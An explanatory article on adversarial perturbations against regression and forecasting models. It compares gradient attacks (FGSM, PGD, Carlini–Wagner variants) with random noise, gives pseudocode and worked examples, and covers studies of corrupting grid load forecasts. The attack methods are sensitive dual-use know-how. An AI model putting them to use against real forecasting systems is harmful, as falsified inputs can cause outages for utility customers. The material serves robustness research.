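# Adversarial perturbations and random noise in regression and forecasting models

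## Numerical predictions and two ways to disturb their inputs

A regression model takes a list of input values and returns a number, such as the price of a house computed from its size and location. A forecasting model takes past values of some quantity and predicts future ones. The inputs to both can be wrong because meters round, drift and fail. Researchers imitate these errors by adding random noise to the data and recording how the predictions change. An *adversarial perturbation* is instead a small change to the input that an attacker chooses, usually with the help of the model's derivatives, to push the output as far off as possible. Random noise of the same size, drawn without looking at the model, is a natural comparison because any extra damage from the adversarial perturbation must then come from its direction.

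### What a forecaster computes

Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, use the usual notation for regression. Each example pairs a feature vector $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, with a real-valued target $y$. A model $f$ with parameters $\theta$ (such as the weights of a neural network) predicts $\hat{y} = f_\theta(x)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce a loss, most commonly the squared error $(y-\hat{y})^2$.

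For a forecaster, $x$ is a *look-back window* of past values, and the *horizon* is the stretch of future steps that the model predicts. Suppose a grid operator's model uses the last 96 hourly values of electricity load to predict the next 24. Real load forecasters usually use other inputs too. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) studies forecasters for Switzerland, where the load was roughly 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts (MW), that also use temperature forecasts and indicators for the hour, weekday and season.

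The derivative of a forecast with respect to one input measures how much the forecast changes, per unit of input, when that input changes slightly. The *gradient* collects these derivatives for one output. In the load model, the gradient of the forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow has 96 numbers, one for each past reading. Each number is the shift in that forecast, in megawatts, per megawatt added to the reading. The *Jacobian* collects the derivatives for all the outputs, so here it is a table with 24 rows and 96 columns.

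Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, use a forecaster small enough to write out in full. It predicts each day's value as 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value from the day before that, and it feeds its own predictions back in to reach further ahead. With Monday at 1 and Tuesday at 2, it forecasts 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. Substituting the first forecast into the second, and both into the third, gives the Jacobian:

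| Forecast | Shift per unit added to Monday | Shift per unit added to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Thursday | −0.3 | −0.35 |
| Friday | 0.21 | −0.475 |

Each row is the gradient of one forecast. Because the model is linear, these entries are the same for any Monday and Tuesday values; in a neural network they vary with the input. The table also shows why an attacker cannot choose all three forecasts freely. Adding to Tuesday raises Wednesday's forecast and lowers Friday's by almost as much. As Alfeld and colleagues point out, no Monday and Tuesday values produce the forecast 1, 10, 10. If Wednesday is 1 and Thursday is 10, Friday must be 4.4.

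### The size of a change

A *norm* measures the size of a perturbation, so it can be used to compare two perturbations. A version of the load model with only three readings, 7,000, 7,200 and 7,500 MW, might forecast the next hour's load as 0.2 times the first, minus 0.3 times the second, plus 1.1 times the third. The forecast is then 7,490 MW, and its gradient is (0.2, −0.3, 1.1). The perturbation (+30, −40, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 70 MW (the sum of the absolute entries), an ℓ2 norm of 50 MW (the Euclidean length) and an ℓ∞ norm of 40 MW (the largest absolute entry). Adding it to the readings raises the forecast by 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 18 MW.

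The *budget* ε is the largest perturbation allowed. A budget of 40 MW in the ℓ∞ norm lets each reading change by up to 40 MW. This allows a change such as (+40, −40, +40), which has an ℓ1 norm of 120 MW and an ℓ2 norm of about 69 MW, so "ε = 40" is hard to interpret without the norm and the unit.

The norm should describe what an attacker could actually do, and Alfeld and colleagues give two examples. A hacker who controls a network of hijacked computers can send a website only so many fake visits per day, which limits the largest single change. A trader with a fixed stock of a commodity can spread it over several days to inflate the apparent supply, which limits the total change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of the sensor. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel discards anything smaller than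 1/255 of the brightness range, so a model should not react to changes below that level. Chen and colleagues let each temperature change by up to 5 °F, well beyond a thermometer's rounding, because the altered temperature curve still looked like the original.

### Random and adversarial changes

Three kinds of random noise are common. Gaussian noise adds an independent draw from a bell curve to each reading, with a standard deviation σ but no hard limit. Uniform noise draws each addition evenly from the range −ε to ε. Random-sign noise adds either +ε or −ε with equal probability, so every reading changes by the full ε. All three treat errors as independent, which suits rounding and electrical interference but not a miscalibrated meter that reads high every hour.

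In the three-reading model, random signs with ε = 40 MW can form eight patterns. The pattern (+, −, +) raises the forecast by 64 MW, and the opposite pattern lowers it by 64 MW. The other six shift it up or down by between 24 and 48 MW. The average shift is zero, and the average absolute shift is 44 MW. An attacker who knows the gradient can copy its signs, (+, −, +), and get the 64 MW shift every time. With three readings, random signs produce the worst pattern fairly often. With 96 readings there are $2^{96}$ patterns, so random signs almost never produce the worst one, and knowing the gradient is a much larger advantage.

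A noise test estimates a model's average error under random perturbations δ, $\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,|f(x+\delta)-y|$, while an attack looks for the largest error within the budget ε, $\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-y|$. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) makes the same distinction for image classifiers, between average-case performance under changes chosen without regard to the classifier and worst-case performance under changes tailored to it. A utility that wants to know how a batch of ageing meters will affect its forecasts needs the average error. It also has reason to care about the maximum if it buys its temperature forecasts from an outside service over the internet, which is the weak point that Chen and colleagues had in mind.

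For a neural network, the search for the perturbation that causes the maximum error can miss it, so the error found under attack is only a lower bound on the true worst case. A "random" baseline sometimes involves a search too. Alfeld and colleagues drew 100 random perturbations and kept the one that served the attacker best. They note that with enough samples, this baseline would approach the optimal attack. Because it measures the best result an attacker could get from repeated random draws, it will look stronger than typical sensor error.

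### No label to flip

Most of the theory of adversarial perturbations was developed for image classification, where the output is one of a fixed list of labels. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, and an attack succeeds if it moves an image across a boundary into the wrong region. Regression has no such boundaries. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, observe that this makes the attacker's aim simpler in one respect, because the attacker only has to move the output as far as possible. Against a classifier, a large movement may fail because it can push the image deeper into the region where it started.

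A forecast that is 3 MW off is only a little worse than one that is 2 MW off, so regression has no natural cutoff for a successful attack. One option is to set a threshold. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires the output to move by at least a chosen amount θ. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which studies models that predict a number from recordings of brain activity, counts a success whenever the output rises by at least 0.2. By that measure, random Gaussian noise succeeded in 0.00% of trials. That result alone doesn't rule out many shifts just below the threshold, but the same experiment also measured ordinary prediction error and found that noise barely changed it.

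The other answer is to report the size of the error instead of whether the attack succeeded. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, say that adversarial attacks on regression still have no formal definition. They use the point within the budget that produces the largest loss, and report the root mean squared error on such points.

Nguyen and Raff argue that in regression, the correct output generally changes when the input changes. If the load really had been 40 MW higher in the last hour, a good forecast for the next hour would be higher too. Classification mostly avoids this difficulty, because a tiny change to a photograph of a cat should not change its label, and several proofs of robustness for classifiers rely on the required change being exactly zero. Only a regression model with a constant output is immune to every perturbation,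 and such a model is useless. Nguyen and Raff still treat the target $y$ as fixed when they compute the damage, though they concede that this is not strictly true.

How much of a shift in the prediction counts as error depends on what the perturbation represents. If it represents a slightly different house or patient, some of the measured "damage" is sensitivity that the model ought to have. If it represents a falsified meter reading, the whole shift is error, because tomorrow's real demand does not depend on what somebody typed into yesterday's record. Some of that error is unavoidable if the model uses the reading at all.

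Numerical errors also have a direction, and predictions that are too high can have quite different consequences from those that are too low. Chen and colleagues simulated a power system that scheduled its generators from the corrupted forecasts. The operator started unneeded generators when forecasts were too high and had too little capacity running when they were too low. In a ten-week test with temperature changes of up to 4 °F, low forecasts forced the operator to cut off some customers on 27% to 31% of days.

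### The first studies

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change, in ℓ2 length, that would make an image classifier assign a label of their choosing, and they also tested random noise for comparison. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, one small network misclassified every training image after changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in that network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. In a separate demonstration, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

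A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, where others had suspected extreme nonlinearity. They also introduced a fast attack that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. For regression, the explanation was the more important contribution because it concerns weighted sums of many inputs and does not use labels.

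Early forecasting work by Alfeld and colleagues was motivated by markets in which one trader profits from another's bad forecasts. Although their title uses the word "poisoning", their attacker alters the past values that a trained model reads, not the training data. They fitted a linear model with a five-day look-back window to US natural gas prices from 2014 and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker, who could only add to past values and had a total budget of 0.1, tried to create price spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days and came close on both. A second attacker, under the same constraints, tried to create two dips of the same size and achieved the later one but fell short on the earlier one. Because the model is linear and the objective is quadratic, standard optimisation software can find the exact best attack, which is not guaranteed for neural networks.

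Adversarial work on nonlinear regression came a little later. In 2018 Nguyen and Raff wrote that surprisingly little of it existed, and they ran their own tests on tabular datasets with between 13 and 482 features. The same year, Balda and colleagues perturbed the inputs of networks that colourise or reconstruct images, whose outputs are also numbers. Forecasting attacks were then mostly adapted from attacks on image classifiers. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the method, which replaces the image with a time series and the classification loss with the mean squared error. Mode and Hoque used it to attack several kinds of neural forecaster. Later work added aims specific to forecasting. Those listed in *INTARG* (2026) include steering a forecast and making a probabilistic forecaster systematically over- or underestimate.

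The adaptation of image attacks to forecasting left out the overlap between successive inputs. In the load example, the model runs every hour, and each new window shares 95 of its 96 readings with the previous one. An attack that computes each window's perturbation separately, as it would for unrelated images, may assign two different false values to the same hour's reading.

### What the attacker can see

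A *white-box* attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute its gradients exactly. A *query-only* attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, but can still estimate the gradient, as Chen and colleagues did, by shifting each input slightly up and then slightly down and comparing the two forecasts. This takes two queries per input, or 192 for the gradient of one output in the 96-reading example. Adding random noise requires neither knowledge of the parameters nor any queries.

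Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker with no access to the model. This attacker trains a substitute on historical data and attacks that instead, hoping the real model will make the same errors. Without an attack, the forecasts of their three neural networks were off by 1.5% to 1.7% on average. With temperature changes of up to 4 °F, the substitute method raised the average error to between 9.0% and 12.7%, and the query method raised it to between 11.7% and 13.1%. The query method did about as much damage as a white-box attack on the one network where they compared the two. The conditions favoured the substitute method, because the substitute belonged to the same family of networks as its target and learned from exactly the same data. They acknowledge that a smaller or different data set could weaken the attack.

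## How gradient methods search for the most damaging small change

The earlier formula for the worst-case error compares the forecast with the true value $y$. A more general version lets the attacker choose what to compare it with:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,r\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

$L$ is a loss such as squared error, and $r$ is the *reference*, the value the attacker wants to drive the forecast away from. To pull the forecast towards a value instead, the attacker makes that value the reference and minimises the loss. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, cover both cases with one formula by multiplying the loss by +1 or −1. They study pretrained forecasters, which learn from many time series and then forecast new ones without retraining.

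### Choosing the reference

The most obvious reference is the true value, which *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* uses to define its attacks. This works in a retrospective test, where a researcher replays last year's load data and already knows the outcome. Someone attacking a live forecast can't use the true value, because pushing tomorrow's 6 p.m. forecast away from it would require knowing tomorrow's load, which is what the utility is trying to predict.

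Zhang and colleagues therefore use the clean forecast, the model's output on the unperturbed input, which the attacker can get by running the model once. Balda and colleagues make the same substitution when they attack a network that colours greyscale photographs, because the attacker generally doesn't know the true colours. They justify this by assuming that the network's output is already close to the truth.

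When an attacker measures damage from the clean forecast instead of the true value, the attack can make the forecast more accurate. Suppose a forecaster computes $f(x)=0.6x_1-0.3x_2+0.1x_3$ from the readings (2, 1, 3), so its clean forecast is 1.20. If each reading can change by up to 0.1, the forecast can move by up to 0.10 in either direction. If the true value is 1.12, raising the forecast to 1.30 increases the error from 0.08 to 0.18, but lowering it to 1.10 reduces the error to 0.02. Both changes move the forecast equally far from its clean value, so the attacker might choose either. Something like this may have happened in a test by Zhang and colleagues, whose attack on a pretrained forecaster called UniTS left its error on a series of US births about 1% lower, on average, than with no attack.

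Setting a target doesn't require the true future values either. Zhang and colleagues build their targets from the clean forecast, multiplying it by a constant and adding an amount that can vary from step to step. A negative multiplier turns a rising forecast into a falling one, and a steadily growing addition creates a false trend. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, instead raise each true future value by 10% of its magnitude, so their target uses information that a live attacker would lack.

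### One step along the gradient

For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best choice is to copy the signs of $g$ at the full size ε, as in the load example. This gives the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),r)\big)$$

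With squared error and the true value $y$ as the reference, the loss gradient is $2(f(x)-y)\nabla f(x)$. In the example it is 0.16 × (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) = (0.096, −0.048, 0.016). FGSM keeps only the signs, so the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the forecast rises by 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10. If the true value had been above the forecast, all three signs would have flipped and the forecast would have fallen by 0.10. The sign of the error therefore determines whether the attack raises or lowers the forecast, and the signs in $\nabla f(x)$ determine which readings move in the same direction and which move in opposite directions.

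Other norms lead to other steps. Balda and colleagues derive a formula for any ℓp norm, as do Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. With $q$ chosen so that $1/p+1/q=1$, the best step is

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}}$$

For the example, with ε = 0.1 in each norm, this gives:

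| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | Shift in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.100 |
| ℓ2 | (0.088, −0.044, 0.015) | 0.068 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.060 |

The ℓ2 step changes each reading in proportion to its weight, and the ℓ1 step applies the whole change to the most heavily weighted reading. The ℓ∞ step causes the biggest shift partly because it is a bigger perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of 0.17.

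These steps are exact for a linear model but only approximate for a neural network. Roth and colleagues analyse networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay switched on. Once a perturbation is large enough to switch some units on or off, the gradient changes, and a step computed at the clean input may be in the wrong direction.

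### Many small steps

The usual remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the *basic iterative method* (BIM). With a step size α smaller than ε, each iteration computes

$$\delta^{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta^{k}),r)\big)\Big)$$

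starting from $\delta^0=0$. The clipping keeps every entry between −ε and ε.

Even against a linear model, small steps help when the attacker is aiming for a specific forecast. Suppose the attacker wants to move the forecast in the example from 1.20 to 1.25. A full FGSM step overshoots to 1.30, which is no closer than before. Steps of 0.02 move the forecast to 1.22, 1.24 and 1.26, and then it alternates between 1.24 and 1.26. Against neural networks, small steps can also make an attack much stronger when there is no target. Balda and colleagues found that repeated steps reduced the colouring network's image quality by more than 10 decibels, which means mean squared error rose more than tenfold.

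*Projected gradient descent* (PGD), from Madry and colleagues, starts from a random point within the budget instead of the clean input. "Projection" means returning to the nearest allowed perturbation after each step. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a step ends at (0.12, −0.06, 0.04). Under the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips this to (0.1, −0.06, 0.04). Under the ℓ2 norm, the perturbation is 0.14 long, so projection shrinks the whole vector to (0.086, −0.043, 0.029). Projection can also enforce other limits. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change only some of the readings, they usually chose the most recent ones, which they had found to be the most sensitive.

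Dong and colleagues added *momentum*, a running total of past gradients that the attack uses to choose its next step. If the gradient for one reading keeps changing sign, its contributions to the total partly cancel, while a consistent gradient builds up. The researchers wanted to escape poor local maxima and find perturbations that also work against other models.

One procedure covers all four attacks:

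```
inputs: model f, input x, reference r, budget ε,
        step size α, number of steps K, momentum factor μ

δ ← 0, or a random draw from [−ε, ε] for each entry
m ← 0
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of L(f(x + δ), r) with respect to δ
    if g = 0: stop
    m ← μ·m + g / ‖g‖₁
    δ ← δ + α·sign(m)        (use minus to approach a target)
    δ ← clip each entry of δ to [−ε, ε]
return x + δ
```

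| Attack | Start | Steps | Step size | Momentum factor μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 1 | ε | 0 |
| BIM | 0 | several | below ε | 0 |
| PGD | random | several | below ε | 0 |
| Momentum | 0 | several | below ε | above 0 |

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the running total. In the formula printed in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, each step uses the total from the previous iteration rather than the updated one. That total starts at zero, so the first step changes nothing.

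### A zero gradient at the clean input

FGSM and BIM both fail when the clean forecast is the reference and the loss is squared error. The loss is then $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$, and its gradient is

$$2\,J(x+\delta)^\top\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian. At δ = 0 the two forecasts are identical, so the gradient is exactly zero for every model. FGSM returns the clean input unchanged, and BIM never leaves it. A researcher who overlooked this would see no change in the forecast and might conclude that the model was perfectly robust.

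The gradient vanishes at the clean input because this loss is a squared distance, which is zero there and can't go lower. Moving away can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged, but the gradient doesn't show the attacker which direction raises it. Absolute error doesn't solve the problem, because it has no derivative at that point.

Balda and colleagues noticed the problem and started from a random perturbation instead. In the three-reading example, a random start at (0.02, 0.05, −0.03) lowers the forecast by 0.006. The gradient there, (−0.0072, 0.0036, −0.0012), is tiny, but its signs are usable. A step of 0.1 along those signs, followed by clipping, gives (−0.08, 0.1, −0.1) and lowers the forecast by 0.088. One more step brings the total reduction to the full 0.10. A random start that raised the forecast would have led to an increase of 0.10 instead.

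Zhang and colleagues used 300 PGD steps with the clean forecast as the reference. They give the update rule but no starting point. They must have avoided the zero gradient at the clean input somehow, because the attack greatly increased the errors of some models. The other two references, the true value and a chosen target, rarely cause this problem. With the true value, the gradient at the clean input is zero only if the forecast is already perfect or doesn't respond to small changes at all. If the target differs from the clean forecast, only the second case can make the gradient zero.

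### Repeated steps and the most sensitive direction

Near the clean input $x$, $f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $x$, so the loss against the clean forecast is approximately $\|J\delta\|_2^2$. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the most damaging perturbation points along the *top singular vector* of $J$, the input direction that $J$ stretches the most. $J$ stretches this direction by its largest singular value, σ, so the forecast moves by about εσ.

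The gradient of the approximate loss is $2J^\top J\delta$. An attacker who replaces the old perturbation with this gradient, rescaled to length ε, gets

$$\delta\leftarrow\varepsilon\,\frac{J^\top J\delta}{\|J^\top J\delta\|_2}$$

This is *power iteration*, a standard way of finding the top singular vector. Any starting perturbation is a weighted sum of singular vectors. Each pass multiplies each component by the square of its singular value, so the component with the largest singular value comes to dominate unless the starting perturbation contained none of it.

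The two-day forecaster of Alfeld and colleagues, whose Jacobian has three rows and two columns, shows how quickly this can happen. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and a start that changes only Monday, the passes give:

| Passes | Change to Monday | Change to Tuesday | ℓ2 size of the forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0703 |
| 1 | 0.086 | −0.051 | 0.0884 |
| 2 | 0.072 | −0.070 | 0.0916 |
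| 3 | 0.067 | −0.075 | 0.0919 |

The perturbation converges to (0.064, −0.077). It lowers Wednesday's forecast by 0.077, raises Friday's by 0.050 and barely affects Thursday's. A model with one output needs only one pass because its top singular vector is the gradient direction, as in the ℓ2 step of the three-reading example.

PGD differs slightly from power iteration because it adds each step to the previous perturbation instead of replacing it. Roth and colleagues prove that the two match exactly in the limit of very large steps, since the projection then removes all but the newest gradient. Smaller steps move towards the same vector more slowly. Their theory applies readily to regression because it compares a network's clean and perturbed outputs before any label is assigned. In a neural network, the Jacobian can change as the perturbation grows, so the match is only approximate. In their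 experiments on image classifiers, however, adversarial perturbations lined up with the dominant singular vectors.

An attacker can run these passes without storing the Jacobian, which matters for large inputs. Balda and colleagues calculate that the Jacobian of a network that reconstructs 680 × 480 colour images has roughly 8 × 10¹¹ entries. The Jacobian of a load forecaster with 96 inputs and 24 outputs has only 2,304, so an attacker could easily compute its top singular vector directly.

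### The smallest change that moves the forecast by a set amount

With a fixed budget, the attacker finds out how far the forecast can move. The reverse problem is to find the smallest perturbation that moves the forecast by at least $t$. This problem may matter more to a grid operator that starts another generator whenever the forecast passes a certain level, because the solution is the least tampering that would start the generator.

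*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* adapts a method that Carlini and Wagner designed for classifiers. The adapted version, CW-R, minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2+c\cdot\max\{f(x)+t-f(x'),\,0\}$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed input. The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty for falling short of the required shift, and it disappears once the forecast has risen by $t$. To lower the forecast, the attacker reverses the signs.

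The constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the three-reading example with $t$ = 0.1, the smallest sufficient perturbation is (0.130, −0.065, 0.022), with a length of 0.147. Each unit of length in this direction raises the forecast by 0.678 and reduces the penalty by 0.678$c$. The total loss falls only if $c$ is greater than 1/0.678, or about 1.47. Below that value the clean input has the lowest loss, and above it the lowest loss occurs exactly where the shift reaches 0.1. An attacker doesn't know this threshold for a neural network, so CW-R searches for a suitable $c$:

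```
c ← 0.01;  low ← 0;  high ← 10,000;  best ← none
repeat N times:
    start ω from a random point
    repeat M times:
        x' ← ½(tanh(ω) + 1)
        loss ← ‖x' − x‖₂ + c · max(f(x) + t − f(x'), 0)
        if f(x') ≥ f(x) + t and x' is closer to x than best:
            best ← x'
        ω ← ω − α · (gradient of loss with respect to ω)
    if this round reached the required shift: high ← c
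    otherwise: low ← c
    c ← (low + high) / 2
return best
```

The tanh function gives a value between −1 and 1, so $x'$ stays between 0 and 1 for any ω. This suits data scaled to that range. The study's pseudocode sets $x'$ equal to the tanh expression, but its printed loss formula adds the expression to $x$, which could push the input outside the range.

The same study puts the penalty into a BIM loop to make an attack called IFGSM-R. This attack can start from the clean input without falling into the zero-gradient trap, because the penalty there equals $t$ and its gradient is the model's own gradient with the sign reversed. Once the forecast has shifted by $t$, the gradient becomes zero and the attack stops. IFGSM-R doesn't minimise the size of the input change, so the experimenters tried budgets from 0.001 to 0.03.

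Feng and colleagues adapted the Carlini–Wagner method to multi-step forecasts. They replaced its penalty with the mean squared error between the forecast and a target sequence $y'$, giving the loss $\|\delta\|_2+\mathrm{MSE}(f(x+\delta),y')$, and clipped the perturbation to a fixed budget of 0.25 on normalised data. This is a compromise between the two formulations, since it penalises large perturbations but doesn't find the smallest one that achieves a given shift.

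Their second attack, Fre-CW, adds a loss based on the *Fourier transform*, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A daily cycle in hourly data, for example, appears as a strong wave that repeats every 24 steps. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the normalised transform, the added loss is

$$|\mathcal{F}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{F}(x)|+|\mathcal{F}(f(x+\delta))-\mathcal{F}(y')|$$

The first part keeps the waves in the altered input close to the original ones, and the second brings the waves in the forecast closer to those in the target. Feng and colleagues use absolute differences because low frequencies tend to be much stronger, and squaring would let them dominate. A weight between 0 and 1 balances this loss against the earlier one. (Their main equation has the clean forecast in place of the target, which would hold the forecast where it started. Their pseudocode has the target.)

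Feng and colleagues tested the attacks on PatchTST, a transformer-based forecaster, using ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer. The mean absolute distance from the forecast to the attacker's target was 0.420 without an attack. PGD reduced it to 0.357, the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack to 0.349 and Fre-CW to 0.340. Fre-CW also came closest to the target on the five other datasets and against a second forecaster, but the gains from the frequency loss were small. They tried four values for the weight of that loss and don't report how many steps PGD took, so differences in tuning could explain part of the advantage.

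They also ran the attacks without a target, trying to move the forecast as far as possible from the truth. On ETTh1, PGD raised the error from 0.405 to 0.531 and FGSM raised it to 0.517, while their own methods, Fre-CW and the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack, raised it to 0.498 and 0.490. They write that both of their methods beat FGSM and PGD, but this was true only on a second dataset. A likely reason is that their methods penalize the size of the perturbation, which tends to keep it below the allowed budget, although an untargeted attack can usually do more damage by using all of it.

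### Where the search fails

A gradient search can miss the worst case even when the model is linear. Suppose the attacker of the two-day forecaster has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and damage is measured from the clean forecast. The best perturbations are (−0.1, 0.1) and its opposite, which move the three forecasts by a combined ℓ2 distance of 0.130. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1) moves them by only 0.071, but it is a local maximum. The gradient there points towards raising both days further, and clipping returns the search to the same point. About 23% of uniformly random starts end at this perturbation or its opposite. The chance that five independent starts all fail is below 0.1%, so it makes sense to run PGD more than once and keep the best result.

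The problem gets much harder with more inputs. Balda and colleagues show that finding the best ℓ∞ perturbation for several outputs at once is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It is hard because the signs that move one forecast the most may cancel out in another. They propose a shortcut that ranks the inputs by their influence and then fixes the signs one at a time. This isn't guaranteed to find the best combination, but it does for the two-day forecaster.

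Gradients can also disappear because of how a model processes its input. Suppose a forecaster rounds each reading to the nearest 0.5 before using it. Readings of 7.20 and 7.24 both become 7.0, so the derivative at 7.20 is zero. A reading of 7.26 becomes 7.5, which may change the forecast considerably, but the gradient at 7.20 does not reflect this. Pretrained forecasters that convert readings into tokens from a fixed vocabulary have the same property. Zhang and colleagues could not usefully run PGD on two such models, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. They instead used a query-only attack, which tries small changes and keeps those that move the output further from the reference. On the US births series, this attack multiplied the average error of Chronos by roughly 2 and that of TabPFN-TS by about 3.5.

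*Gating* may partly block gradients. TimeMoE, another pretrained forecaster, contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a gate sends each input to only a few of them, so the gradient contains little information about what the unused experts would have done. The query-only attack did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD on all eight datasets. On weather data from Jena in Germany, PGD raised the average error by 4%, while the query-only attack raised it by 41%. For three forecasters without this kind of gate, PGD did more damage in 23 of 24 comparisons.

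An attacker with full access to a model can also run a query-only attack, so the 4% result reflects a failed search, not TimeMoE's robustness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gate disrupts the gradients, which fits the pattern but remains a conjecture. A step size that doesn't suit TimeMoE could have a similar effect. Random sampling inside a forecaster, or the many denoising steps of a diffusion model, can complicate gradients in other ways.

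Researchers on image classifiers call the same problem *obfuscated gradients*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences whose designers called them secure against white-box attacks and, according to Balda and colleagues, got past seven.

Only an upper bound that holds for every allowed perturbation can rule out a larger error. For a linear model with weights $w$ and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the largest possible shift in the output is exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For a ReLU network and an ℓ2 budget, Roth and colleagues describe a bound based on the product of the largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices. If these values are 3 and 4 in a two-layer network, no perturbation of length ε can move the output by more than 12ε. Such bounds can be extremely loose, because they are reached only if every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. If the strongest attack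 found on that network moves the output by 0.5ε, the true maximum could be anywhere from 0.5ε to 12ε.

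## Why a directed change does more damage than noise of equal size

For a linear model, we can calculate exactly how much more an attack shifts a forecast than random noise of equal size does. The same results hold approximately for a neural network if the perturbation is small enough that the gradient hardly changes. If $g$ is the gradient of a forecast with respect to its $d$ inputs, a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the forecast by $g^\top\delta=\sum_i g_i\delta_i$.

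### Attack and noise of the same length

Suppose the attack and the noise both have ℓ2 length ε. The shift is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2\cos\theta$, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient $g$. The attacker sets θ to zero, which gives the largest possible shift, $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.

Random noise points in no particular direction. If $u$ is a random vector of length 1, its $d$ squared entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each of them averages $1/d$. Rotating the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient makes cos θ the first entry of $u$, so $\cos^2\theta$ also averages $1/d$. This gives

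$$\text{worst shift}=\varepsilon\|g\|_2,\qquad \text{root-mean-square shift from noise}=\frac{\varepsilon\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d},\qquad \text{ratio}=\sqrt d$$

For the load model with 96 readings, the ratio is about 9.8, whatever the weights. In high dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The chance that a random direction causes at least half the worst shift falls from 50% with three inputs to less than one in a million with 96.

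The worst shift, $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, does not contain $d$, so a large ratio can mean that noise is harmless, not that the attack is unusually strong. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example with a linear image classifier. A perturbation of length 0.1 was enough to change the label, however many pixels the images had. The length of noise needed to do the same grew with the number of pixels, and at 2,500 pixels it was at least 15 times the length of the attack.

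That paper contains an early proof of the √d gap for linear classifiers. It compares the perturbation lengths needed to change a label, whereas a regression test compares the output shifts caused by perturbations of a fixed length. For a linear function the two comparisons are equivalent, because a direction that shifts the output a tenth as much needs ten times the length to produce the same shift.

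The same researchers trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. To change the label, an attack needed a length of 0.08 on average, while random noise needed 0.97, about 12 times as much. The images have 784 pixels, so √d is 28. Most of the difference between 12 and 28 comes from the noise threshold, which they defined as the length at which 1% of random draws change the label. In a bell curve, the top 1% of draws lie at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 28 divided by 2.33 is 12.

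### A limit on each reading

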